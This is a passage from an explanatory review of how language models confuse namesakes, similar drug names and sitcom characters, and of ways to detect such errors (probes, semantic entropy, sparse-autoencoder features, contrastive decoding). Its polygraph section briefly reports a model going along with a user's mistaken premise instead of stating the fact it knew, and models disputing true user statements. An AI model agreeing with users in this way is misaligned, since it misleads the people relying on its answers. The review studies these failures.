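| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama 2 scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. It copied sentences accurately from the passages but combined those about different people into one biography. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version of D-FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 does the grouping. This version ranked the three models in the same order but gave Llama 2 86.4% on the same texts, so it missed much of the mixing.

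When the passages covered several namesakes but the model wrote about only one, it chose the person whose article had the most page views in 45% to 55% of cases. The passages covered about 2.2 namesakes on average, so choosing at random would have given a similar result. Fame seems to have had little influence on the choice, unlike frequency in the overshadowing experiments.

These errors show that putting the facts in the prompt does not always prevent mix-ups, but for the same reason they do not show that the models' weights confuse the two Hanleys. Profiles almost always prevented mix-ups in the newer models that compared Witten with Einstein, though those two men, unlike the Hanleys, have different names.

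### Keeping namesakes apart

Two papers from August 2026 suggest that newer models can separate namesakes well if they get a little context. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) tried to extract GPT-5.1's factual knowledge. They asked it for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about everything named in its answers, and so on. After 70 days, the resulting knowledge base, GPTKB 2.0, held 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million people, places, works and other entities.

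GPT-5.1 supplies names without unique identifiers, so the program had to determine whether each new "Munich" meant the German city or the 2005 film. It gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, the fact containing the name and short descriptions of up to five similar entries. For example, if the fact is that "Munich" is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, the name must refer to the film. A second check compared descriptions of entries with identical names.

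In the finished collection, 131,990 entities share 41,275 names. That is about one entity in 12, and a program that identified entities by name alone would have merged them. The collection has 309 separate entries called "Faculty of Law" and 113 called "Terminal 1". The researchers checked samples of 100 decisions by hand:

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Keep two entries with the same name apart | 100% |
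| Merge a mention into an entry with the same name | 98% |
| Merge a mention into an entry with a different name | 91% |

The program made more mistakes when it merged different names than when it merged identical ones. An identical name is at least a cue to check for a second entity.

Relying on names can also cause the opposite problem, where one entity appears many times. A version that used names alone listed 365 members of the Eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 listed 30 and the actual number is 21. Most of the extra entries were probably countries listed under several names, since merging namesakes would have lowered the count.

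These checks measure how well GPT-5-mini sorts names when it can read descriptions, not whether GPT-5.1 remembers the right facts about each namesake. Human checkers judged 94.5% of 200 sampled facts true and 2% false, but the researchers report no separate rate for entities that share a name. Some of the false facts may be true of a namesake.

In the companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* by Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), an AI judge with web search rated 92.8% of the facts true when it could read a description of the subject. Without the description, it rated 80.0% of the same facts true, and the share it rated false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. The judge must have misread some facts in the second case, perhaps by taking them to be about a namesake.

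Shared names are especially common among places. In the database behind *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026), 17.1% of 51,249 place names are ambiguous, and 55.6% of the US names also belong to another US place. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* shows that in Llama 2 7B, the embeddings of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state start out mixed together, but the surrounding words have separated them by the eighth layer. If a question gives no such context, the model has no basis for separating them.

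Models recognise researchers more easily when their names are distinctive. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates that recognition depends roughly on the product of four things: a researcher's citations, how unusual their name is, whether they are known for a named tool, and how much people write about their field. Each can change the result by a factor of two to five. The effect of names fits the prediction about crowding, because a common name is a cue with many facts attached. But the data may also be at fault, since citation records can merge namesakes too.

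In a follow-up study, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other entities. The prompts gave each person's role and field, which should rule out most namesakes. A model got credit only for a specific fact about the right person. A biography of the wrong person and an answer of "unknown" both scored zero, so the scores cannot show how often the models described a namesake.

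### Names that only resemble each other

Models also connect names with similar spellings. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three models reliably recognised famous people from slightly altered versions of their names. This helps when a user mistypes a name, but it could harm a little-known person whose real name is one letter away from a celebrity's.

Medicines are a harder case because official naming systems deliberately give related drugs the same ending, such as "-cillin" for penicillins. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on the ending instead of recalling facts about the particular drug. They gave ten models invented names such as "dimicillin", which combines a meaningless beginning with a real ending. The models treated these names as real medicines more often than names in which both parts were invented.

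Mo and colleagues then examined 70 answers that had treated an invented drug as real. In 22 of them, every claim could be traced to real drugs. Another 33 mixed such claims with invented ones, and 15 contained only invented claims.

These answers show where the false claims came from, but not how many were intrusions. An invented drug has no correct facts that a similar drug's facts could replace. A claim that is true of every penicillin can be traced to real drugs, even though it would only be a guess based on the drug's category.

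Real drugs are more informative. For 653 of them, Mo and colleagues estimated how much of a model's response depended on the ending alone. They replaced the beginning, the ending or both with meaningless letters and computed

affix score = (P(real ending only) − P(neither part real)) / (P(whole name) − P(neither part real))

In questions about what a drug treats, P is the probability that the model says "yes", which they take as a sign that it regards the drug as real. A score near 0 means that the ending does little by itself, and a score of 1 means that it has as much effect as the whole name. The study gives four examples from OLMo 3 7B:

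| Drug | Affix score | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Zolpidem | 0.13 | A correct description |
| Minocycline | 0.21 | A correct description |
| Seliciclib | 1.43 | Targets, trials and results from other "-ciclib" cancer drugs |
| Antazoline | 2.27 | The mechanism of naphazoline |

The antazoline answer looks like an intrusion, since it gives the mechanism of one drug with a similar name. The seliciclib answer draws on several competitors, as can happen in the linear memory when many weak matches add up. Mo and colleagues chose these four drugs as illustrations and do not report how often such errors occur across all 653 drugs.

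When OLMo had to pick a drug's definition from a list, it relied on the ending of the drug's name slightly more for drugs that were rare in its training text (a correlation of −0.21). This suggests that similar names matter most when a model has learned little about the drug itself. But the correlation was close to zero for questions about what a drug treats.

### Wrong answers that are popular

The studies of names start from pairs or groups that seem easy to confuse. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, started from the errors instead. They asked six models who directed about 11,000 films, who performed about 2,200 songs and where about 13,300 basketball players were born. They then compared each wrong answer with the right one in two ways:

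- *Popularity* is the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about the person or city.
- *Co-occurrence* is the number of Wikipedia articles that mention it together with the film, song or player in the question.

About 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the topic, were more popular than the right answer. About 20% to 40% co-occurred with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend to give familiar names when they can't recall the right answer.

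The first range is less striking than it looks, because if a model picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones, about half would be more popular than the right answer. The other five models' figures for films and songs, 44% to 64%, are not far from half. ChatGPT's wrong answers about films were typically less popular than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions compared with 21.

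Popularity clearly mattered for basketball players, where 69% to 79% of the other five models' wrong answers named a more popular city. But these errors look like category guesses. ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong answers named only about 1,150 different cities, and the typical wrong answer was a city with pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct city. A model that names a large American city whenever it does not know a player's birthplace would produce this pattern without confusing the player with anyone else.

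About four in five of ChatGPT's wrong answers about films and songs were different from one another, so it was not repeating a few stock names. The errors could be intrusions, but the study did not test this by comparing similar films with dissimilar ones.

The co-occurrence figures raise a different problem, because they can include errors that do not confuse one film with another. In Ni and colleagues' example, a model names a film's producer when asked for its director. This is a sign of interference, because two facts about the film compete for the same cue. The co-occurrence effect was also much weaker in the other five models, where only 5% to 16% of wrong answers about films and songs co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did.

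Ni and colleagues grouped questions by how often the subject and the right answer co-occurred. Within each group, the models did better when those co-occurrences made up a larger share of the subject's overall popularity. This is consistent with the prediction about crowding, since we would expect it if a subject's other facts interfere with recalling the right one.

However, their correlations show the opposite. With co-occurrence and the answer's popularity held constant, almost every model was more accurate about more popular subjects. Both results can be true if the groups were broad, because questions with a larger share would then also tend to have higher co-occurrence. As with Anderson's question about Ted Kennedy, more famous subjects have both more facts and more practice, and these data do not separate the two.

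When ChatGPT answered questions about films and songs incorrectly, it tended to be more confident in wrong answers that co-occurred more often with the subject in Wikipedia (correlations of 0.50 and 0.66). So the errors that come from a real connection may also be the ones it gives most confidently. However, Wikipedia counts only approximate the training text, and the correlations do not establish a cause.

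### The wrong man takes the polygraph

*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a July 2026 study by the blogger shubhamg, examines one such confident error in detail. It describes an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry denies watching the soap opera *Melrose Place* and his girlfriend, a police officer, arranges a polygraph test. Jerry asks his friend George, the show's habitual liar, for help. George refuses to coach him and offers only the line that became the study's title.

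shubhamg asked Claude Opus 4.8 about the plot in a hasty message full of typing errors, which correctly said that Jerry was the one hiding his taste in television. The model replied that it was George. In its version, George dates a police officer named Gwen, and Jerry coaches him and speaks George's famous line. Jerry does have a girlfriend called Gwen, but in an episode three seasons later.

This answer combines two of the errors that look alike. George and Jerry swap roles within one event, and the girlfriend's name seems to come from another. The name is weaker evidence of a mix-up than it first appears, because the show has so many girlfriends that a model guessing plausible names will sometimes produce a real one. In other runs, models called her Celia, Tara, Gretchen or Gail, none of which the episode uses.

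To measure how often the error occurred, shubhamg sent the question to several Claude models repeatedly, with web search off. The table shows how often they named the wrong character. In the last three columns, the user had already named the right one:

| Model | Direct question | Original message | Original message with claude.ai's instructions | Typing errors removed, with claude.ai's instructions |
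|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Opus 5 | 7 of 90 (8%) | 2 of 30 (7%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 (14%) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 0 of 36 | 8 of 36 (22%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 (100%) | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

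Anthropic gives these instructions to its models on its chat website, claude.ai. At first, shubhamg suspected that the instructions had caused the error, but Opus 4.8 made fewer mistakes with them than without them.

Opus 4.8 almost always answered correctly when asked directly, so the fact was in its weights, but whether the model used it depended on the user's wording. shubhamg then tested five better-known facts with both tidy and messy wording, and the model never wrongly corrected the user about them. On the polygraph question, switching from tidy to messy wording raised the errors from 1 in 8 to 5 in 8. Messy wording seems to cause errors only when the model's memory of a fact is weak. This fits the linear memory, in which a slightly altered query causes the most errors when the right answer scores only slightly higher than the alternatives.

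A low error rate does not always mean that a model knows the answer. Sonnet 4.6 never contradicted the original message, but when asked directly, it named George 20 times and Elaine 16 times, and never named Jerry, so it had evidently been agreeing with the user. Haiku 4.5 declined to answer the direct question all 36 times.

The models also replaced Jerry with different characters. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 chose George, while Sonnet 5 chose Elaine or Kramer and attributed the plot to other episodes. If related features always made the same two characters overlap, we would expect separately trained models to make the same swap. These answers don't support that idea, but one question is too little evidence to reject it.

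shubhamg's explanation is that a more "fluent" version of the story beats the true one, either because people retell it more often or because it suits the character better. The episode's own dialogue presents beating a lie detector as something George would do. But a model might name George in any plot about lying, which would be a guess based on his character and not an intrusion from a particular scene. The study had eight control questions without a tempting wrong answer, which might have helped, but shubhamg never ran them.

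A second example fits the idea of a popular retelling better. In *Arrested Development*, George Michael sets fire to the family's banana stand with his father Michael's approval. When the user said this, 11 of 16 answers included the false objection that Michael had done it alone. Michael's boast about burning it down is the famous line, and it may have displaced what actually happened. Messy wording made no difference here.

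More thinking did not prevent the polygraph error. Opus 4.8 was wrong in 10 of 15 runs at low effort and 9 of 15 at high effort. In a separate test with an optional search tool, Opus 4.8 answered from memory in 45 of 48 runs, and 18 of those answers were wrong. Opus 5 answered from memory 33 times in the same test without an error.

#### How far the results reach

The fall from 63% to 7% is too large to be chance, even with 30 runs each. But it is weak evidence of how much Opus 5 improved in general. shubhamg chose the question because Opus 4.8 had failed on it, and any other model would probably do better on a question chosen that way. On the direct question, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8, mostly at low effort, where it was wrong in 6 of 25 runs.

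The 63% is also not an estimate of how often Opus 4.8 makes such errors. When shubhamg tried eight facts with less extreme wording, Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user in 6 of 40 runs, and Fable 5 in none. All failures by Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 in this test, including those where a model accepted a false statement from the user, came from the same three sitcom questions. Fifteen further questions about films, books and television produced only one clear case of a wrong character.

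shubhamg published a plan before collecting data, but most of the results come from later, exploratory tests. Of the plan's six predictions, one held: more thinking did not help. Two failed, two never got a test, and the last concerned errors about real people, which did not occur.

One person wrote the questions, and all the systematic data come from a single company's models. shubhamg's first grading program took the first character named in an answer as the model's choice, which produced about ten false discoveries. Claude models, mostly Fable 5, then read the answers, and shubhamg checked some of them by hand. This grading has a weakness, because Fable 5 also took the test and got a perfect score. However, the transcripts are public, and it is usually easy to see which character an answer puts in the chair.

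### Real people in the wrong role

When a model swaps real people rather than sitcom characters, the error can damage someone's reputation. In 2023, ChatGPT described Brian Hood as one of the people convicted in an Australian bribery scandal, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed it. According to shubhamg, the case led to the first threat of a defamation suit against an AI company.

The error resembles the polygraph answer, since the model connected Hood with the right scandal but described him as one of the guilty. Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how it arose. ChatGPT did not normally search the web in early 2023, so the model's memory is a likelier source than a retrieved page. Details about another person with the same name could enter an answer from either source. The biographies in Chiang and Lee's paper show how this can happen when a search returns pages about both people.

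shubhamg tried to reproduce the Hood error with eight questions about real people, five of them written to tempt a model into confusing accuser and accused. The Claude models never swapped the roles, even when the user suggested the false version. On the more obscure questions, however, they sometimes built names out of real fragments. They mentioned a "Lexington Committee", for example, though the real body was the Lexow Committee, which its investigator had given his name. That is a recombination of familiar parts, though a less harmful one than a false conviction.

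The models also questioned true statements about real people. When asked about the sinking of the *Empress of Ireland*, one model stated the official finding plainly. But in all five runs where the user stated the same finding, the model disputed it, called it "alleged" or asked for a source. The model evidently had the fact in memory but did not use it to check the user's statement.

Eight questions are too few to show that such role swaps have become rare. The five written for this test were about dead people and settled records, on which there is plenty of consistent text. A question about a living person who appears in only a few news reports about someone else's crime would be a harder test.

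## Detecting a mix-up

When a model says Ingrid Solberg was born in Tromsø, a reader can't tell from the sentence that this is actually Astrid Solheim's birthplace. Researchers have looked for warning signs in how much a model's answers vary, in its hidden states, and in the effect of removing part of the question. Most of these methods are designed to detect wrong answers of every kind. Intrusions are especially hard to detect because a model may give the same one every time with high confidence.

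Many of these studies score a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers when someone asks the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures this spread. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and

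semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose that, of ten answers about Solberg's birthplace, four are Oslo, three are Bergen, two are Tromsø and one is Trondheim. The entropy is 1.28, which is a clear sign of doubt. If all ten answers are the same, the entropy is 0, whether that answer is Bergen or Tromsø.

The method detects disagreement, so it misses a mix-up when every sample gives the same wrong answer. A moderate lead in score can be enough to cause this. If Tromsø scores 5 points higher than Bergen, the right answer, and no other city is in contention, softmax gives Bergen a probability of 0.7%, and only about one in 15 sets of ten samples will include it.

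Self-consistency uses repeated answers to choose a reply, usually the most common one, rather than to flag possible errors. If the model usually answers with the competitor, this makes the error more likely. Zhang and colleagues tried a version in which the model picks the most consistent of its own answers. On their tests of overshadowing and related errors, it did worse than the model's single most likely answer in 9 of 14 comparisons. They suggest that this method reinforces the bias towards popular knowledge.

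Sampling works better when the model sometimes gives the right answer. In shubhamg's polygraph test, Opus 4.8 named the wrong *Seinfeld* character in 19 of 30 replies to the messy message. If the other replies all named Jerry, five samples would have included a disagreement about 89% of the time. Rewording the question would also have helped, because the model almost never made the error when asked directly.

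Asking a model whether it is sure is less useful. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew various players, films, songs and cities. It leaned towards "yes" even for those where it had got every test question wrong.

### Reading the hidden states

A model's hidden states may contain signs of an error that its answer does not show. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for such signs with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on hidden states. They collected answers from four Mistral and Llama 3 models, labelled each one right or wrong, and trained a probe to predict the label. A linear probe of this kind typically computes

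P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the hidden state and training chooses the weights w and the constant b.

Earlier researchers had usually read h at the last token of the question or of the reply. Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUROCs were:

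| Signal | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probes did not transfer well to other tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another, it usually did better than chance but rarely better than the model's own output scores. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall. Catching intrusions would therefore probably require training a probe on examples of them.

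Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states behind a single answer. Across the four models, the AUROCs were:

| Pattern in 30 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
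| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 0.61–0.68 |
| The same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |

A stable intrusion would belong in the last row, which has the lowest scores. But each score measures how well a probe distinguishes one pattern from all the others, so the probe may be confusing some of these errors with other kinds of error, not with right answers. The last row must also include errors unrelated to similar entities, such as a common misconception the model learned from its training text.

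The hidden states sometimes indicated the right answer even when the model rarely gave it. Orgad and colleagues had the error-detecting probe choose among the model's 30 answers to each question. In some cases this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, including for questions on which the model gave the right answer at least once but repeated one wrong answer at least half the time. A majority vote fails on such questions by definition, so any method that departs from the majority has room to improve on it. The probe must still identify the right answer among the 30, which is impossible if the model gives the competing wrong answer every time.

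### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may associate Barack Obama with Chicago so strongly that it names Chicago both when asked where he studied, which they count as correct, and when asked where he was born, which is wrong. If the same association produces both answers, a probe may detect little difference between them.

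They tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after the block and M is their average,

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

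The divergence ranges from 0, if nothing changes, to a maximum of 0.69. If one answer falls from 90% to 10% and another rises from 10% to 90%, it is 0.37.

Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was higher than the average for right answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. Llama 3 gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated.

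They then disturbed the computation at three points, layer by layer:

- They corrupted the hidden states at the person's name.
- They blocked attention from the name to the last token of the prompt, five layers at a time.
- They corrupted the hidden state at that last token.

Each change affected right answers and associated errors in much the same way and in the same layers. Unassociated errors depended much less on the name. The attention result is partly circular, because Cheang and colleagues had used attention to sort the errors. They acknowledge this and regard the other two interventions as independent support.

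The hidden states at the last token show why a mix-up is hard to detect. By layer 25 of Llama 3, the states for different unassociated errors still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. For right answers and associated errors, the average had fallen to about 0.2 because each state now carried information about a particular person. The unassociated errors formed a cluster that a probe could find, but the associated errors were mixed in with the right answers.

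Every detector that Cheang and colleagues tried on Llama 3 did far worse on associated errors:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

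An AUROC of 0.49 means that the model was as confident in its associated errors as in its right answers.

These errors were also concentrated among well-known people. Associated errors made up about 1% of all Llama 3's errors in the bottom third of the popularity scale and 29% in the top third. Of all answers about people in the top third, 52% were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. At one threshold in the study, a detector caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers. If those rates applied to 1,000 answers about people in the top third, the detector would catch 84 of the 140 associated errors but also flag 167 right answers.

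Training the model to refuse was no more selective. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, 28% of questions that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When they trained it on questions that had produced associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

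An associated error is not necessarily an intrusion from a similar entity. Obama himself lived in Chicago, for example, and the study did not check whether any wrong answer was true of somebody else. Some associated errors may be guesses. If a model invents a father who shares the person's surname, blocking the name will change the answer a great deal, although the model recalled nothing about the family. But if Solberg's name brings up Solheim's birthplace, that error should also depend heavily on the name, so these detectors would probably miss it.

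### A familiar name

Many chat models can decline to answer when they do not recognise a name. Ferrando and colleagues traced this ability in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of many possible features, only a few of them active at once:

x ≈ Σ aⱼ dⱼ + b

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active it is and b is a constant. They counted a player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature they then computed

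separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

Some features in the middle layers separated known entities from unknown ones well for all four kinds of entity. The feature for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film title "20 Angry Men", so a name did not count as known just because it closely resembled a famous one.

These features also affect behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

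The same features also regulate recall. The attention heads that extract facts normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall one of his papers.

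Psychologists distinguish familiarity, the sense of having met something before, from recollection, which brings back details. Someone may be sure they met a woman at a conference but not remember where she works. The "known" features resemble familiarity because they respond to the person rather than to the fact being requested. If a model has learned Solberg's profession and employer well but her birthplace poorly, the features should still respond to her name. They would also respond to Solheim's name, so they cannot reveal that the model has retrieved a fact about the wrong woman.

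Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal tied to the whole question. They read the chat model's hidden state just before it began to answer and found a feature that was more active before wrong answers. It also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its AUROC was 0.73, even after they excluded the questions the model refused. They did not report whether the feature responds before a confident, stable error, which is when a warning would be most useful.

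### Distance from a stored fact

Another approach is to compare a hidden state with those that the model produces when it recalls facts correctly. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to give a five-digit code for each of 1,600 invented identifiers. For each identifier i, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over several wordings of the question to get a centre mᵢ. The warning signal for a new question is the distance from its hidden state h to the nearest centre:

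margin = minᵢ |h − mᵢ|

When asked for identifiers it had never learned, the model often made up a code with high confidence. The margin separated invented codes from correct recall with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for the entropy of the output. Although these scores are close, a rule based on entropy would have had to reject 99.5% of the correct answers to catch every invented code, while one based on the margin rejected none. On 196 real factual questions, the margin scored 1.000 and entropy 0.622. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the margin scored 0.858.

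The margin is much less useful when the model has stored the right fact but something competes with it. Liang and colleagues created this conflict by training the model on one code and then putting a different one in the prompt, and the AUROC fell below 0.75. In 96% of these cases the nearest centre belonged to the right identifier, so checking which centre was nearest would not have exposed the error either.

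This conflict is between the prompt and the weights, not between two stored facts, but the limitation probably applies to intrusions too. If the model answers a question about Solberg with Solheim's birthplace, the hidden state may lie close to a valid memory. A detector would also need a centre for every fact it protects, which is easy for 1,600 codes but much harder for a general-purpose model.

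The invented codes matched codes that the model had learned for other identifiers 17 to 21 times as often as chance would predict. But only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the identifier whose centre was nearest. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to a bias in the output layer. A wrong answer can therefore be a code learned for another identifier, even if that identifier is not the closest one in this space.

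*Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention* uses measures from the theory of associative memory, including the margin between the best match and the others. In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, this margin was slightly larger for right answers. A probe that combined 15 such measures reached an AUROC of 0.66, which is better than chance but too low to rely on.

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, give an example that looks much more like interference. A question about the technology entrepreneur Elon Ganor led a model to answer "Musk", because the words "Elon" and "tech" pointed strongly to the more famous man. Their method combines several interpretability tools to draw a network of the associations behind an answer, and then computes

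strength = total weight of the correct associations / total weight of all active associations

Models with lower average strength made more errors (a correlation of −0.863). This score cannot flag a mix-up when the right answer is unknown, because someone needs that answer to decide which associations are correct. The correlation is also less surprising than it seems, since we would expect a model with weak correct associations to answer wrongly. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the competing pathways. The method may help explain a known mix-up, but they did not test whether it can find new ones.

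The timing of a check may also matter. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports that disturbing a model's hidden states at layer 20, for a single step while it was writing, turned a correct run into a wrong one 58% to 67% of the time. The reverse intervention repaired at most 29% of wrong runs, against a baseline of 10%. If the same holds for intrusions, a follow-up question in the same conversation may come too late, and it would be safer to check the fact in a new one.

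### Hiding part of the question

Zhang and colleagues designed a method for errors in which a model ignores a detail in the prompt. When they asked Qwen's chat model for a famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Their method, Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge (CoDA), looks for the neglected word and then increases its influence:

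1. *Hide a word.* CoDA masks one token of the prompt X at a time, which gives a shortened prompt X′.
2. *Compare the predictions.* For each plausible next token y, it computes log [p(y | X) / p(y | X′)]. A negative value means that y was more likely without the hidden word. CoDA adds up the negative values.
3. *Reward new candidates.* It adds a bonus for tokens that are plausible only when the word is visible, and uses the total to decide whether the model has neglected that word.
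4. *Subtract the default.* Once it has found a neglected word, it scores each candidate that both prompts support by log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′), applies a similar adjustment to the new candidates, and picks the highest score.

Suppose Bengio has a probability of 40% with the word "African" and 60% without it, while a suitable researcher has 20% with it and 2% without it. Bengio's score is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and the other researcher's is ln(0.2/0.02) = 2.30. The less likely answer scores higher because its probability depends on "African" being there.

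The published rule for step 3 is unclear. Zhang and colleagues write that a positive total indicates a neglected word, but in their formulas the total becomes positive through a bonus for tokens that escaped overshadowing. A positive total should therefore mean that the word had an effect.

The largest gains came from tests in which a model has to resist a familiar answer. For Llama 2 7B, the share of exactly correct answers changed as follows:

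| Test | Most likely answer | CoDA |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a proverb with an unusual ending | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| Follow a passage in which the answer has been swapped | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| Recall the time of an event from the overshadowing experiments | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall random tokens from the same experiments | 20.8% | 46.8% |
| TriviaQA | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Natural Questions | 22.1% | 24.3% |

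CoDA made little difference on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which contain ordinary factual questions. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 42.7% to 41.2%.

CoDA predicted errors with an accuracy of 18% to 53%, depending on the model and the test. Asking the models in advance whether they were confident had an accuracy of 0% to 5.3%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often CoDA raised false alarms, so it is hard to judge how useful its warnings would be.

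CoDA is unlikely to correct an intrusion that comes from a similar name. Suppose a model gives Tromsø 50% and Bergen, the correct answer, 30% as Solberg's birthplace, and that hiding her surname lowers them to 1% and 3%. Each city's score is the log of the ratio between its two probabilities, which is ln 50 = 3.91 for Tromsø and ln 10 = 2.30 for Bergen. Tromsø's lead grows because the model used the surname but linked it to the wrong person. The associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' study also depend strongly on the name in the question.

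### Questions about the competitor

A check for interference would start with a concept that the model may be confusing with the one in question. The simplest check is to ask for Solberg's birthplace and Solheim's in separate conversations. If both answers are "Tromsø", the model may be giving one person's birthplace for the other.

A match is only a reason to look further. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such pairs, 50 answers are intrusions and all 50 produce a match. If 10% of the other 950 pairs also match, because the two people really come from the same place or because the model guesses the same city for both, that adds 95 matches. Only about a third of the 145 matches would then be intrusions. The check also fails if the model swaps the two birthplaces, since its answers would differ. Someone must also choose the neighbour in advance, perhaps by looking for a similar name, a similar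 career or closely overlapping keys in the model's layers.

None of the detection studies described here measured how well this comparison works. More general self-checking has some support. Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed Chain-of-Verification in 2023. In this method, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them separately and then revises the draft. They found that this reduced errors. However, the questions are about the claims in the draft and need not mention a competing concept.

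A second option is to ask the model for the fact that separates the two entities. Hu and colleagues came close to testing this by asking separate yes-or-no questions about Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. When a model made a wrong choice, it still answered both questions correctly in 36% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. In each of those cases, a program that compared the answers with the choice would have found a contradiction. But Hu and colleagues wrote the questions around a known difference between two known candidates, and a user who does not suspect a mix-up would not know what to ask.

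For longer texts, a program can link each claim to one identified person and check it against a source about that person, as D-FActScore does with Wikipedia. This method has been tested more directly than the other checks aimed at competitors, and the automatic version missed much of the mixing that human readers found. It should detect an intrusion that the model produces consistently and confidently, because it does not depend on the model's confidence. It cannot help if no reliable source covers the person, or if the program links the claims to the wrong person.

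### Asking for a source

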